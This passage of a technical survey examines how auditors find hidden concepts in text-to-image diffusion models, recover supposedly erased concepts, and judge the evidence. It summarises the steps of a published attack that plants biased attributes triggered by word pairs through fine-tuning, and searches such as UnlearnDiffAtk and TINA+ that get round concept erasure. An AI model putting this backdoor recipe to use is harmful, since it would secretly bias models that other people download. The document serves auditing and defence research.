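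PromptMiner's recovered prompts were only slightly closer in meaning to the originals than BLIP's, with similarity scores of 0.664 and 0.660. The search mainly found prompts that produced closer images. An auditor who wants the trigger itself therefore has the same problem with reinforcement learning as with gradient search.

### An illustrative cost comparison

With the settings that Kowalczuk and colleagues used, 50 steps with a batch of 8, an embedding search needs 400 forward and 400 backward passes through the U-Net. A reinforcement-learning search that generates 1,000 pictures with 50 steps each needs 100,000 forward passes, because guidance runs the U-Net twice at every step. Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, the embedding search takes as much computation as 1,200 forward passes, about 83 times less than the reinforcement-learning search.

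The embedding search requires example pictures, the model's weights and enough memory for backpropagation, and it returns vectors that may not correspond to any prompt. The reinforcement-learning search requires only a score and returns text.

The gap is much smaller if both searches have only a score to work with. DPO-Diff has to run the sampler roughly halfway to get each gradient, which takes about 50 forward passes with guidance, so twenty gradient steps take about 1,000 passes. The evolutionary stage generates about 60 complete pictures, which adds 6,000 passes. The total of 7,000 is about a fourteenth of the number needed for 1,000 rewarded pictures. PromptMiner's budget of roughly 200 pictures would take 20,000 passes at the same settings.

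The 1,000 pictures are also an assumption. That number could be more than enough when the reward gives partial credit, but it would almost certainly be too small for the yes-or-no reward in the single-token example. Training a general policy takes much more compute. Hao and colleagues used 32 V100 GPUs for two and a half days, or 1,920 GPU-hours, to train Promptist, which can then rewrite a new prompt without another search.

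The auditor should use the same search budget for negative controls as for the suspected concept. With gradients, the number of steps needed distinguished memorised photographs from others. A reward search could use the number of pictures generated before the first success in the same way, but that number can vary greatly by chance, so the auditor would need repeated runs for both the suspected concept and the controls.

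### When reinforcement learning is worth the cost

Reinforcement learning is most clearly useful when the auditor cannot get the model's weights. If a company offers an image model only through a website, the auditor can still score the pictures it returns. The score need not be differentiable, so it could be the yes-or-no result of a copy detector, or the judgement of a photographer who marks the pictures that resemble her work. Relying on a person's judgement limits how many pictures the search can score.

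Real tokens also make a successful search easier to interpret. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 49,408 carry about 78 bits of information, far too little to describe a particular photograph in detail. If a five-token prompt reproduces that photograph from many seeds, most of the detail must come from the model. This argument applies to any short hard prompt, including one found by gradient search. It is much weaker for a general concept such as a cartoon fox, which five tokens can be enough to describe.

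Promptist's trained policy works on prompts it has never seen, as long as the goal is still an attractive picture. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* that such systems need retraining when the reward changes. In an audit, each suspected concept may require a new reward. A policy that takes a description of the target as input could in principle handle new concepts, but an auditor would have to test it on hidden concepts that were not in its training.

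Kim and colleagues' method, RATTPO, avoids retraining by using a large language model to search for prompts. The language model compares high- and low-scoring prompts, suggests what might raise the score and writes new prompts to test each suggestion. RATTPO tries 160 prompts. After 80, it had already beaten the final scores of the other methods that had no advance information about the reward. But it has to keep the meaning of the starting prompt, so it is not designed to find an unrelated trigger. If all 160 prompts earned zero, the language model would also have no high-scoring prompts to compare with low-scoring ones. *PromptEvolver* (2026) also searches in ordinary language without gradients, using evolutionary optimisation.

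Searching so many prompts remains difficult even with larger policies and better rewards. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2023) report in *MultiPrompter* that the size of the prompt space often makes reinforcement learning settle on a poor policy. They have several policies take turns writing parts of one prompt, so each policy has a smaller problem to solve. They tested this on image quality, where partly good prompts still earn a reward.

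A search that relies on a score can exploit the score's mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt. Each reward introduced its own bias, and all shared a blind spot. The paper used the rewards to retrain image models, which can change far more than a prompt search can, but a prompt search can also select pictures that a scorer overrates. The auditor should therefore confirm a finding with a different scorer or with people who did not provide the reward.

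No published work seems to have tested reinforcement learning for finding hidden concepts in image models yet, and Yuan and colleagues did not include it as a baseline in their audit of shared models. The nearest auditing work is *Differences That Matter* (2025), which examines models that answer questions about pictures. It trains an auditor to write questions for the audited model and instructions for a diffusion model, which makes or edits the test pictures. The auditor's reward is high when the audited model's answer differs from those of several reference models.

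An auditor of image models could try a similar reward. The auditor would give a fine-tuned model and its base model the same prompt and starting noise, then reward the policy for prompts that make their pictures differ. This would not require an example of the hidden concept. But fine-tuning may also change the style of every picture, so the reward would have to ignore differences that appear for ordinary prompts. If the trigger were rare, the policy would still get no reward for it until it wrote enough of the trigger to change the picture.

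## Recovering a concept the prompt does not mention from images alone

Sometimes the auditor already has a prompt whose images keep showing a hidden concept the prompt does not mention, and needs to put that concept into words. *Beyond the Prompt* does this with EmbGA, a genetic algorithm that uses a separate CLIP model to compare candidate words with the images. EmbGA uses no gradients from either model and does not run the image model once it has the images.

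### Backdoors with ordinary trigger words

The hidden concepts in the experiment come from an attack described in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024). The attack makes a model add an attribute whenever two common words appear in the same prompt, so users can set it off by accident.

To plant a bald president in a red tie, for example, the attacker has GPT-4 write prompts that mention the attribute along with the triggers "president" and "writing", and uses Midjourney to generate the pictures. The attacker then deletes the attribute from the captions and fine-tunes a model on 400 of these pictures. The training data also includes 400 clean pictures for each trigger word on its own, so that the model learns to add the attribute only when both words appear. The pictures still match their captions well enough to pass a filter that rejects pairs with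 a CLIP similarity below 0.3. The published version, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), reports that an attack costs $10 to $15.

The table shows how often the attribute appeared in 6,000 pictures per case, generated from 300 varied prompts that contained both triggers. The first three cases use SDXL and the others use Stable Diffusion 2.

| Trigger words | Attribute | Backdoored model | Clean model |
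|---|---|---:|---:|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 68.5% | 8.6% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 80.8% | 18.2% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% |

When Naseh and colleagues used one short prompt per case, the average rose to about 94 per cent. But the clean model drew an old person in 43.9 per cent of the pictures for "Chinese" and "eating", so an auditor could find this attribute in a model that nobody had tampered with.

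### How EmbGA searches

The auditor has a prompt $x$, a set of pictures $\mathcal I$ generated from it, and a CLIP model. EmbGA looks for a fixed number of tokens $c$ that, when added to the prompt after a comma, make the text match the pictures best on average:

$$S(c)=\frac1{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal I}\hat u_c\cdot\hat v_I=\hat u_c\cdot\bar v .$$

Here $\hat u_c$ is CLIP's vector for the extended prompt and $\hat v_I$ is its vector for a picture, both scaled to length one. The second form follows because the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average picture vector, $\bar v$. CLIP therefore needs to process the pictures only once, and each new candidate takes one pass through the text encoder.

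Averaging also limits what the search can detect, because it discards the differences between pictures. Added words can raise the score without describing anything missing from the prompt, for example by saying more about presidents or about the typical look of a Midjourney picture. EmbGA uses only $\bar v$, but an auditor who has a clean model might address this by generating pictures from the same prompt with that model, computing their average $\bar v_0$, and maximising $\hat u_c\cdot(\bar v-\bar v_0)$ instead. This would favour words that fit the suspect pictures better than the clean ones.

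The search starts with a population of random token sequences and scores them all. To choose a parent, it draws three sequences at random and keeps the best, and it repeats this to get a second parent. It then creates two offspring by mixing the parents' token embeddings at each position $i$:

$$\hat o_i=r_i\,\hat p_{0i}+(1-r_i)\,\hat p_{1i},$$

with a new random $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each position and each offspring. Next comes mutation. With a probability of 0.1 per position, EmbGA picks a random vocabulary token $w$ and moves the embedding part of the way towards it, to $\alpha\hat o_i+(1-\alpha)E(w)$, where $\alpha$ is also random.

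The result is a soft prompt, so EmbGA replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding before scoring the sequence. Each offspring replaces the parent it resembles more, but only if it scores higher than that parent. This keeps the population diverse and prevents one early high-scoring sequence from dominating it. After a set number of generations, EmbGA returns the sequence with the highest score.

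*Beyond the Prompt* attributes EmbGA's advantage over ordinary genetic search to these small steps, because a point between two embeddings should have a related meaning. However, projection may undo many of the steps. If all tokens were a distance of 1 apart, the midpoint between two tokens would be 0.5 from each of them and $\sqrt{1-0.25}\approx0.87$ from any third token, so projection would always return one of the two. Crossover would then only copy a token from one of the parents, and mutation would insert a random token about half the time and otherwise do nothing.

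Real tokens are not equally spaced, and EmbGA will sometimes produce a related word. But some of its stability at high mutation rates may come from replacing fewer tokens than the discrete version does at the same nominal rate. A discrete search with position-by-position crossover and half the mutation rate would be a useful baseline.

### What the experiment tested

The benchmark has six cases, one for each row of the table above. Its pictures come from Midjourney rather than from backdoored models. For each case, a language model combined the clean prompt and the hidden concept into ten prompts, and Midjourney generated 50 pictures from each. The search used the 500 pictures and the clean prompt, but not the words that had produced the hidden concept.

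The experiment therefore tests whether a search can name something that is in a set of pictures. It does not show that EmbGA can audit a backdoored model. A real audit may be harder because a backdoored model does not add the attribute every time. Even with a single prompt, Einstein wore a top hat in only 74.3 per cent of pictures, and the pictures without the hat would weaken its effect on the average vector.

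All methods used the same small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and added ten tokens. AutoPrompt, GCG and PEZ used CLIP's gradients. DiscreteGA is a genetic algorithm that changes tokens directly, while EvoPrompt and OPRO use a language model to propose candidates. With a large budget, the two genetic algorithms had populations of 4,000, while the methods that use a language model had 100 candidates because each one takes so long. A second comparison limited every method to 100 candidates.

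*Beyond the Prompt* measured success by CLIP alignment, which is essentially what the search optimizes, and by a grounding score. The grounding score is the average of points that another language model gives each token: 1 if the token explicitly describes the hidden concept, 0.5 if it does so implicitly and 0 if it is unrelated. The table gives the average grounding score over the six cases and the time for one run.

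| Method | Grounding, large budget | Seconds | Grounding, 100 candidates | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EmbGA | 0.088 | 473 | 0.034 | 13 |
| DiscreteGA | 0.059 | 461 | 0.035 | 13 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.080 | 313 | 0.035 | 78 |
| GCG | 0.072 | 294 | 0.056 | 60 |
| PEZ | 0.024 | 223 | 0.012 | 24 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.077 | 15,319 | 0.077 | 15,319 |
| OPRO | 0.077 | 26,868 | 0.077 | 26,868 |

EmbGA had the highest CLIP alignment and grounding with the large budget. With 100 candidates, AutoPrompt and GCG, which rank replacement tokens by gradient, had the highest alignment.

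EmbGA's lead in grounding is fragile because it depends on the old-person case, where EmbGA scored 0.209 and AutoPrompt 0.143. Over the other five cases, AutoPrompt averaged 0.068 and EmbGA 0.063. EvoPrompt and OPRO ran only once per case, and one more explicitly relevant token in a single case would have put either of them ahead of EmbGA.

All the scores are low. An average of 0.088 over ten tokens amounts to less than one explicitly relevant token, and EmbGA scored only 0.038 in the case of the bald president with a red tie. A low-scoring sequence can still give the auditor a useful clue, since one with the word "old" and nine unrelated tokens would score only 0.1, but the auditor would have to pick out that word without knowing the answer.

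High CLIP alignment is also weak evidence that the recovered concept is correct. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, every discrete optimiser found text with higher CLIP similarity to the images than the original prompts had. EmbGA can overfit to CLIP in the same way.

*Beyond the Prompt* also tested five of the methods on 300 ordinary COCO photographs, giving each method about 200 seconds. GCG and AutoPrompt reached higher alignment (0.465 and 0.463) than EmbGA (0.445). EmbGA had the best grounding, at 0.114, but this was only slightly above DiscreteGA's 0.109.

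### Whether avoiding gradients helps

The gradients in these experiments come from CLIP, as they do when Wen and colleagues use PEZ to find a prompt for a picture. No method tested here differentiated through a diffusion model, so the results don't show how EmbGA compares with PH2P or with a search that uses the denoising loss. The baselines also didn't include a policy-gradient search.

Anyone can download CLIP ViT-B/32, so an auditor who uses it can also compute its gradients. Avoiding gradients becomes useful when the scorer is a closed model that returns only a number. EmbGA could use such a scorer, but it would still need a table of token embeddings from another model to generate candidates.

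More importantly, EmbGA needs no new images after the initial 500, whereas a reward search keeps generating them. But EmbGA can only describe images that already show the concept. It cannot try prompts that might bring the concept up, as a reward search can.

### An example

*Beyond the Prompt* illustrates the method with the prompt "Image of a Chinese person eating noodles at a restaurant". The pictures show old people, although the prompt does not mention age, and the words shown for the search include "grandfather" and "ageing". If two out of ten words were explicitly relevant, the grounding score would be 0.2, close to EmbGA's average for this case.

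The genetic algorithm can find a pair of words such as "grandfather" and "ageing" in stages. A sequence containing either word will probably score better than one with neither, and if the two words are in different positions, crossover can then combine them in one offspring. The auditor still has to recognise that these two words belong together and that the other eight in the sequence may mean nothing.

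Next, the auditor can check the suggestion by asking a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, whether the person in each picture looks old. Naseh and colleagues used LLaVA for such yes-or-no questions. In a check of 500 pictures covering two of the attributes, its answers matched human judgements 97.6 per cent of the time for skin colour and 90.4 per cent for the top hat.

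The auditor then has to ask the same question about pictures from a clean model. In the experiments by Naseh and colleagues, the rates were 68.8 per cent for the backdoored model and 43.9 per cent for the clean one. With 100 pictures from each model, all from different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 25 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Without the clean model, the auditor would know only that most of the people look old. The gap could still come from unbalanced fine-tuning data instead of a deliberate attack.

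### A prompt that already works, and a concept CLIP can see

EmbGA needs a prompt that already contains the trigger. It is unlikely to find the red tie from pictures generated with the prompt "a president at a dinner", because the backdoor also needs the word "writing". Naseh and colleagues consider it infeasible to try every combination of trigger words, and EmbGA does not help with that search.

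However, one of the two trigger words can produce part of the effect on its own, so an auditor who happens to try it may notice the backdoor. "Professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7 to 59.7 per cent, while "president" alone raised the rate of bald men with red ties only from 8.5 to 18.6 per cent. Once an auditor has a prompt that triggers the full effect, the usual word-by-word deletion can narrow down the trigger, but this method can't reconstruct a trigger without such a prompt.

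The concept also has to affect CLIP's vector for the whole picture. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect backdoors by checking for low CLIP similarity between a prompt and its picture. On average, this caught 71.9 per cent of the triggered pictures but flagged 42.5 per cent of the harmless ones. It often failed when the backdoor changed only one object or the style, because the rest of the picture still matched the prompt. EmbGA compares many candidate texts with an average over many pictures, which may help, but it depends on the same kind of whole-picture vector.

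*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes planted biases that look different in different contexts. A list of ten tokens chosen to match an average picture seems poorly suited to describing such biases.

### Asking a vision-language model instead

An obvious alternative is to show a vision-language model the images and the prompt and ask what the prompt leaves out. *Beyond the Prompt* tested neither this nor an ordinary captioner as a baseline. This is a serious omission, because *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* had already found that BLIP-2's captions were closer in meaning to the original prompts than PEZ's text was.

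Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, tested the idea on backdoored models. They used the method of Naseh and colleagues to plant 17 attributes, such as a mohawk, a cowboy hat or a Nike T-shirt, each in a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 2. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a prompt and a few pictures generated from it, and asked it to list suspicious attributes. Gemini identified the planted attribute with 68.1 per cent accuracy from three pictures and 91.6 per cent from ten. Facial features were the hardest to identify, at 73.0 per cent.

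These numbers are probably higher than an auditor should expect, because people had removed ambiguous pictures beforehand, and Cai and colleagues ran the detector on several overlapping groups of pictures and counted the best result. The detector's accuracy also can't be compared directly with EmbGA's grounding score, which falls with every irrelevant token. Asking one question about ten pictures is still much simpler than running a genetic search over 500, and the answer is in plain language.

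A hidden concept is hard to identify from images alone because every picture contains things its prompt does not mention. BlackMirror has a vision-language model list the objects in a picture and compares them with those in the prompt. When it treated any mismatch as a sign of a backdoor, it flagged 93.1 per cent of harmless pictures, often because of an ordinary object such as a tree.

BlackMirror therefore adds a second stage, which deletes from the prompt objects that the picture showed correctly, generates new pictures from the shortened prompts, and checks whether the mismatch persists. The deleted words are unlikely to be the trigger, so a planted attribute should remain while accidental details disappear. This reduced the false-positive rate to 15.1 per cent, and BlackMirror still caught 95.4 per cent of the triggered prompts. The same check would work on words from EmbGA, provided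 the auditor can generate pictures with the model.

A false-positive rate of 15.1 per cent is still high for routine screening. If 10 prompts out of 1,000 contained a trigger, BlackMirror would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 150. Persistence also does not distinguish a planted association from one the model learned from its ordinary training data, because both can survive changes to the prompt.

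## Erased concepts: what a successful search proves

Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as churches or the style of Van Gogh. Researchers often test the result by searching for an input that brings the concept back. If the search succeeds, they conclude that the erasure only hid the concept.

Many erasure methods seem likely to hide concepts rather than remove them, because they mainly change the matrices that connect the text to the picture. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the key and value matrices of cross-attention hold 2.23 per cent of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27 per cent in SDXL. Editing these matrices may stop the word "church" from producing churches but leave the model able to draw them. However, as with memorised photographs, a concept that a search finds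 may have come from the search rather than the model.

### UnlearnDiffAtk

The standard gradient search over tokens is UnlearnDiffAtk. It requires the erased model's weights and a picture of the erased concept, which usually comes from the original model. It changes a few tokens in the prompt to minimise the erased model's denoising loss on that picture:

$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\in\Delta}\ \mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,c(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k))\rVert_2^2\right].$$

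Here $\theta'$ is the erased model's weights, $k$ is the number of editable positions, and $c$ is the text embedding of the resulting prompt. Each $\pi_j$ assigns a weight to every token in the vocabulary. The loss can guide the search because a diffusion model usually predicts the noise best when the prompt describes the picture, which lets it also work as a classifier.

The weights at each position must be non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weightings, $\Delta$, is called the probability simplex. A gradient step can move the weights outside this set, so the search then moves them to the nearest point in it by subtracting the same number from every weight and setting any negative results to zero. For example, if a step gives three tokens the weights (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), subtracting 0.15 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the third token drops out. The finished prompt contains only real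 tokens.

In their object tests, Deng and colleagues let the search change only three tokens. Most of the picture's detail therefore has to come from the model, as with other short hard prompts, but three tokens are enough to name related concepts. A model that no longer responds to "church" might still draw one from "chapel" and "steeple". The developer would be right to call that a failed erasure, although the model may have composed the church from those related concepts.

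Reported success rates vary widely. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with one object erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Averaged over four objects, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 99.5 per cent of cases against the weakest of eight erasure methods, but in only 6 per cent against STEREO, which was designed to resist such attacks.

An attack's success rate means little without the rate for ordinary prompts. When Deng and colleagues erased ten objects from SDXL at once, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against STEREO in 73.8 per cent of cases. But ordinary prompts already produced the objects 72.15 per cent of the time, so the erasure had mostly failed before the search began.

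### Searching without text

Xiang and colleagues' TINA+ gives the erased model an empty prompt and searches for starting noise that leads to a target picture. Like UnlearnDiffAtk, it requires the model's weights and a picture of the concept, but it optimises the image latent instead of the prompt.

With a deterministic sampler called DDIM, the starting noise fully determines the picture. Inversion follows the sampler's steps in reverse, from the picture's latent $z_0$ to the starting noise $z_T$. Each step has to satisfy

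$$z_t=a_t z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,t,\varnothing),\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}},$$

where $b_t$ depends only on the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to use the noise prediction from the previous latent, but with an empty prompt the errors build up and the picture loses the details of the concept. The first version of the method, *TINA* (2026), instead adjusts $z_t$ by gradient descent until the two sides agree.

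### A random network can reproduce the target

Xiang and colleagues also ran this first version on an untrained U-Net with random weights. A classifier still recognised the target concept in 60 per cent of 50 Van Gogh pictures and 88 per cent of 50 portraits of a celebrity. Ordinary DDIM inversion, without optimisation, reached 48 and 86 per cent.

Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by $a_t$, so the starting "noise" is a faint copy of the picture, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$. Generation divides by the same factors and recovers the picture exactly. The picture comes entirely from the starting latent, not from the network. This latent has 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's own latent, so it can store any picture.

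The faint copy is much smaller than real noise. Its squared norm, which Xiang and colleagues call its energy, would be below 100 in Stable Diffusion, compared with about 16,384 for random noise. They observed a similar collapse in energy with the random network. With $D=16{,}384$, the expected energy of a noisy version of the target is

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D .$$

TINA+ measures how many standard deviations the energy lies from its expected value $m_t$, using $r_t=(\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is the variance. It adds the penalty $\max(0,-r_t-10)^2$ to the loss, which applies only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. Near the starting noise, one standard deviation is about 181, so the energy can fall about 11 per cent below its expected value without a penalty.

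TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the steps are nearly identical and numerical errors matter most. It adds random noise to the picture and starts from there. This change alone reduced the random network's success rates to 28 and 60 per cent, and the energy penalty reduced both to zero.

The penalty prevents the failure it was designed for, but it depends on only one number at each step, the latent's energy. A latent can have the right energy and still contain detailed information about the target.

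### Results for twelve erasure methods

Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods, each on the types of concept it was meant to erase. The table gives success rates in per cent for objects and Van Gogh's style. The object figures are averages over churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The table omits the twelfth method, UCE, which edits cross-attention directly and was tested only on explicit content. TINA+ also had a higher success rate than UnlearnDiffAtk in the explicit-content tests.

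| Erasure method | How it works | UnlearnDiffAtk, objects | TINA+, objects | UnlearnDiffAtk, Van Gogh | TINA+, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FMN | Reduces attention to the concept | 99.5 | 89.5 | 56 | 70 |
| SPM | Adds a small adapter | 89.0 | 86.5 | 88 | 74 |
| ESD | Retrains with negative guidance | 50.5 | 78.0 | 32 | 60 |
| SalUn | General unlearning method | 49.0 | 82.5 | – | – |
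| EraseDiff | General unlearning method | 43.5 | 84.5 | – | – |
| SH | General unlearning method | 10.0 | 86.0 | – | – |
| AC | Retrains towards a neutral concept | – | – | 77 | 72 |
| MACE | Edits attention and adds a LoRA | – | – | 56 | 72 |
| RECE | Repeatedly edits cross-attention | – | – | 64 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | Trains against adversarial prompts | 8.5 | 85.0 | 2 | 68 |
| STEREO | Erases embeddings found by attacks | 6.0 | 72.5 | 0 | 46 |

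TINA+ also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered one for 42 of 50 target pictures.

When the erased concept is an object, TINA+ succeeds at a similar rate against every erasure method, while UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate ranges from 6 to 99.5 per cent. Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure methods break the link between the text and the concept but leave the model's visual knowledge in place. But TINA+'s rates would also be similar if it could make any competent image model reproduce almost any picture.

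The random network does not rule this out, because it lacks both general image knowledge and the target concept. People use DDIM inversion to edit their own photographs, so a trained model can often reconstruct pictures it has never seen. Xiang and colleagues did not test a trained model that had never learned the concept.

The paper offers the U-Net's activations as further evidence. The starting noises found for the four objects did not form separate groups, but the activations they produced did. However, the noises for each object went through a different erased model, so the groups may partly reflect differences between the models. Running all the noises through one model would help separate the effect of the noises from that of the models.

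### Least-action auditing

TINA+ can succeed with starting noise that the model would almost never sample at random. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates how likely the erased model is to produce the concept in ordinary use. Counting generated pictures works when the concept appears often, but if 1,500 pictures contain no churches, the rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent. Zhu's method pushes the generation towards the concept and measures the smallest push that produces it.

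Let $E$ be the event that the finished picture shows the concept, and let $u_\tau$ be the push at time $\tau$. In theory, the minimum cost is exactly the negative logarithm of the event's probability:

$$-\log P(E)=\min_u\ \mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\int\lVert u_\tau\rVert^2\,d\tau\right],$$

where the minimum covers every push that always leads to $E$. A concept that appears in 2 per cent of pictures would have a cost of about 3.9. Zhu calls this cost the barrier.

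The search uses gradient descent to learn one push for each denoising step, with the diffusion model's weights frozen. Its main version requires two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, to both detect the concept, which makes it harder for the search to exploit one detector's mistakes. It uses no example picture as a target, so information about the concept comes mainly through the detectors.

Zhu checked the estimates by generating 1,500 pictures from each erased model with ordinary prompts and counting how many showed the concept, using detectors that were not part of the search. The table compares UCE and RECE on three objects.

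| Object | UCE barrier | UCE pictures with object | RECE barrier | RECE pictures with object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Church | 75.9 | 85.9% | 279.4 | 7.0% |
| Garbage truck | 90.0 | 76.7% | 268.7 | 1.3% |
| Parachute | 156.3 | 21.4% | 283.8 | 1.3% |

The higher barrier goes with the lower rate in every row, but the barriers are far from true log-probabilities. The UCE model's barrier of 75.9 would mean a probability of about 10⁻³³, but the model drew churches in 85.9 per cent of pictures. Zhu therefore claims only that the barriers rank the models correctly.

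Across 31 erased models, the average barrier from the simpler one-detector version was 257.6 for ESD, 145.9 for UCE and 4.2 for SLD. SLD steers generation away from the concept but leaves the weights unchanged. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that erased the same concept, the method with the higher barrier produced the concept less often.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because 11 of the 18 comparisons involve SLD, which has a barrier near zero and hardly suppresses the concepts under these prompts. The barrier also ordered the other seven correctly, but four compare UCE with RECE on objects and three concern explicit content. A much simpler measure, the size of the change to the cross-attention weights, ordered 18 of 19 pairs correctly when Zhu predicted each concept from the others. Unlike this measure, the barrier doesn't require the original model's weights.

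A high barrier is also weak evidence of removal, since a better search might find a lower one. When Zhu increased the optimisation steps from 60 to 150, the barrier for churches after RECE fell from 240 to 146. Some models with high barriers also remained vulnerable to attacks through the prompt.

Zhu then used the audit to repair the models. He took directions from the optimised trajectories and from pictures in which the concept had reappeared, and edited the models to suppress those directions. For golf balls after UCE, this reduced the rate from about 81 to 4.1 per cent, while suppressing the same number of random directions left it at 53.8 per cent. For churches after RECE, the repair reduced the rate from 7.1 to 2.1 per cent, while random directions raised it to 8.8 per cent. The church repair also changed unrelated pictures more than Zhu's preset limit allowed. These tests are evidence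 that the audit found something the models use to generate the concept.

### Reactivating sparse features

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit, SAE-Audit, which changes the activations inside the erased model. The auditor needs both the original and the erased model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a small number of active features, is trained only on the original model. The auditor then compares matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, and looks for features that distinguish the two prompts in the original model but distinguish them less after erasure.

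SAE-Audit selects 30 such features, ten in each of three blocks of the U-Net, and adds their original strengths back during generation. Within each block, this adds the same vector at every image location and denoising step, for all test prompts. As a control, Shi and colleagues assign the same strengths to other features chosen at random.

The SAE-Audit study tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 were suitable for the audit, and the study counted the concept as recovered in 40 of them. It recovered objects in 21 of 23 cases but artistic styles in only 5 of 19. But the total of 40 takes the better result from two ways of choosing the blocks, after both had been tested on the same scenes. Used alone, one way recovered 22 and the other 37.

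A fresh test with the settings fixed in advance gave a much weaker result. For cats erased with UCE, the exploratory test recovered the concept in 76 per cent of pictures. In the fresh test, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures and in none of the 48 controls. The difference from the controls suggests that the intervention has a real effect, but the exploratory rates are probably too high. On FLUX, with a dog breed as the target, the result was 11 of 48, barely above the control's 8 of 48.

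Some pictures also contained cat fur without a cat. In a separate sample, three people judged whether each picture showed a cat in the requested scene. They judged that 10 of the 20 pictures with the selected features did, compared with 1 of the 20 with random features.

The random control shows that the direction of the added vector matters, but that direction comes from the original model. Adding it can produce the concept even when the prompt describes something else. Shi and colleagues therefore claim only that the erased model responds to the direction, and leave open how much information about the concept the model still contains.

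In their comparison with other methods, a search over the starting noise without a target picture succeeded in only 9 per cent of object tests. This low rate makes it more plausible that the target picture contributes much of TINA+'s success, although the prompts, detectors and search methods differ from those of Xiang and colleagues.

### Erasing a concept with the audit in mind

Deng and colleagues designed an erasure method, AVCE, to pass audits that bypass text. AVCE first searches for embeddings that have the same effect as the concept's name but lie far from it. It then changes the cross-attention matrices so that these embeddings no longer produce the concept. To suppress the concept's visual features, it also edits self-attention, which passes information between image locations and receives no text directly. Finally, it fine-tunes both types of layer.

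The AVCE paper claims that AVCE reduces attack success by a factor of 4.92 and improves audit scores by a factor of 3.84 compared with the strongest existing method. After AVCE erased ten objects from SDXL, plain prompts produced them 8.15 per cent of the time, down from 87.23 per cent. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate to 16.7 per cent, and two other prompt attacks raised it to 14.5 and 17.2 per cent. These rates are much lower than STEREO's, but STEREO mostly failed to erase the objects in this test.

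The audit that bypasses text starts with a picture of the concept, adds noise up to 60 per cent of the way to pure noise, and uses the erased model to restore the picture with an empty prompt. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the noisy latent is about 0.40 times the picture's latent plus 0.92 times noise. A model could therefore restore much of the layout without having learned the concept.

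Deng and colleagues also define one of the two audit scores, the Concept Retrieval Score, as the similarity between the restored picture and the original, but they treat a high score as evidence of removal. AVCE scores 0.82, and the other methods with reported scores are between 0.14 and 0.26. Taken literally, this means that objects are restored best after AVCE erases them. The other score, a classifier's confidence that the restored picture shows the concept, suggests the opposite, at 0.18 for AVCE and 0.62 for STEREO, so the definition may be wrong.

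AVCE also uses signals from this kind of audit during erasure, so passing the audit is not independent evidence of erasure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one audit method and did not test attacks adapted to AVCE or try to restore the concepts by fine-tuning. Testing AVCE with TINA+ would be informative, as long as the same search fails for concepts the model never learned.

### Separating the model's knowledge from the search's

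The most useful control is a trained model that never learned the concept. Ideally, the auditor would train the same architecture on the same data without pictures of the concept, then run the same search. Training a large model is expensive, so the auditor could instead train a small one, or search the erased model for comparable objects too new or obscure to have been in its training data. As with memorised photographs, the control search must use the same number of steps.

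Suppose an auditor gives a 50 per cent chance that a concept is still in the model, and the search finds 83 per cent of concepts that are present, the average for TINA+ on objects. If the search also reproduces 70 per cent of absent concepts, a success raises the probability only to 54 per cent. If it reproduces 5 per cent of them, a success raises the probability to 94 per cent. None of these papers measures this false-positive rate on a trained model without the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk is known to give false positives on LoRA models.

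Other controls rule out narrower explanations. Running the search on a random network shows whether the search can store the picture by itself, and using random features shows whether any disturbance of the same size would work. Giving the erased model ordinary prompts shows whether there was anything to recover. Zhu's repair test suppresses what the search found. If the concept then appears less often in ordinary use, the model was probably using what was suppressed.

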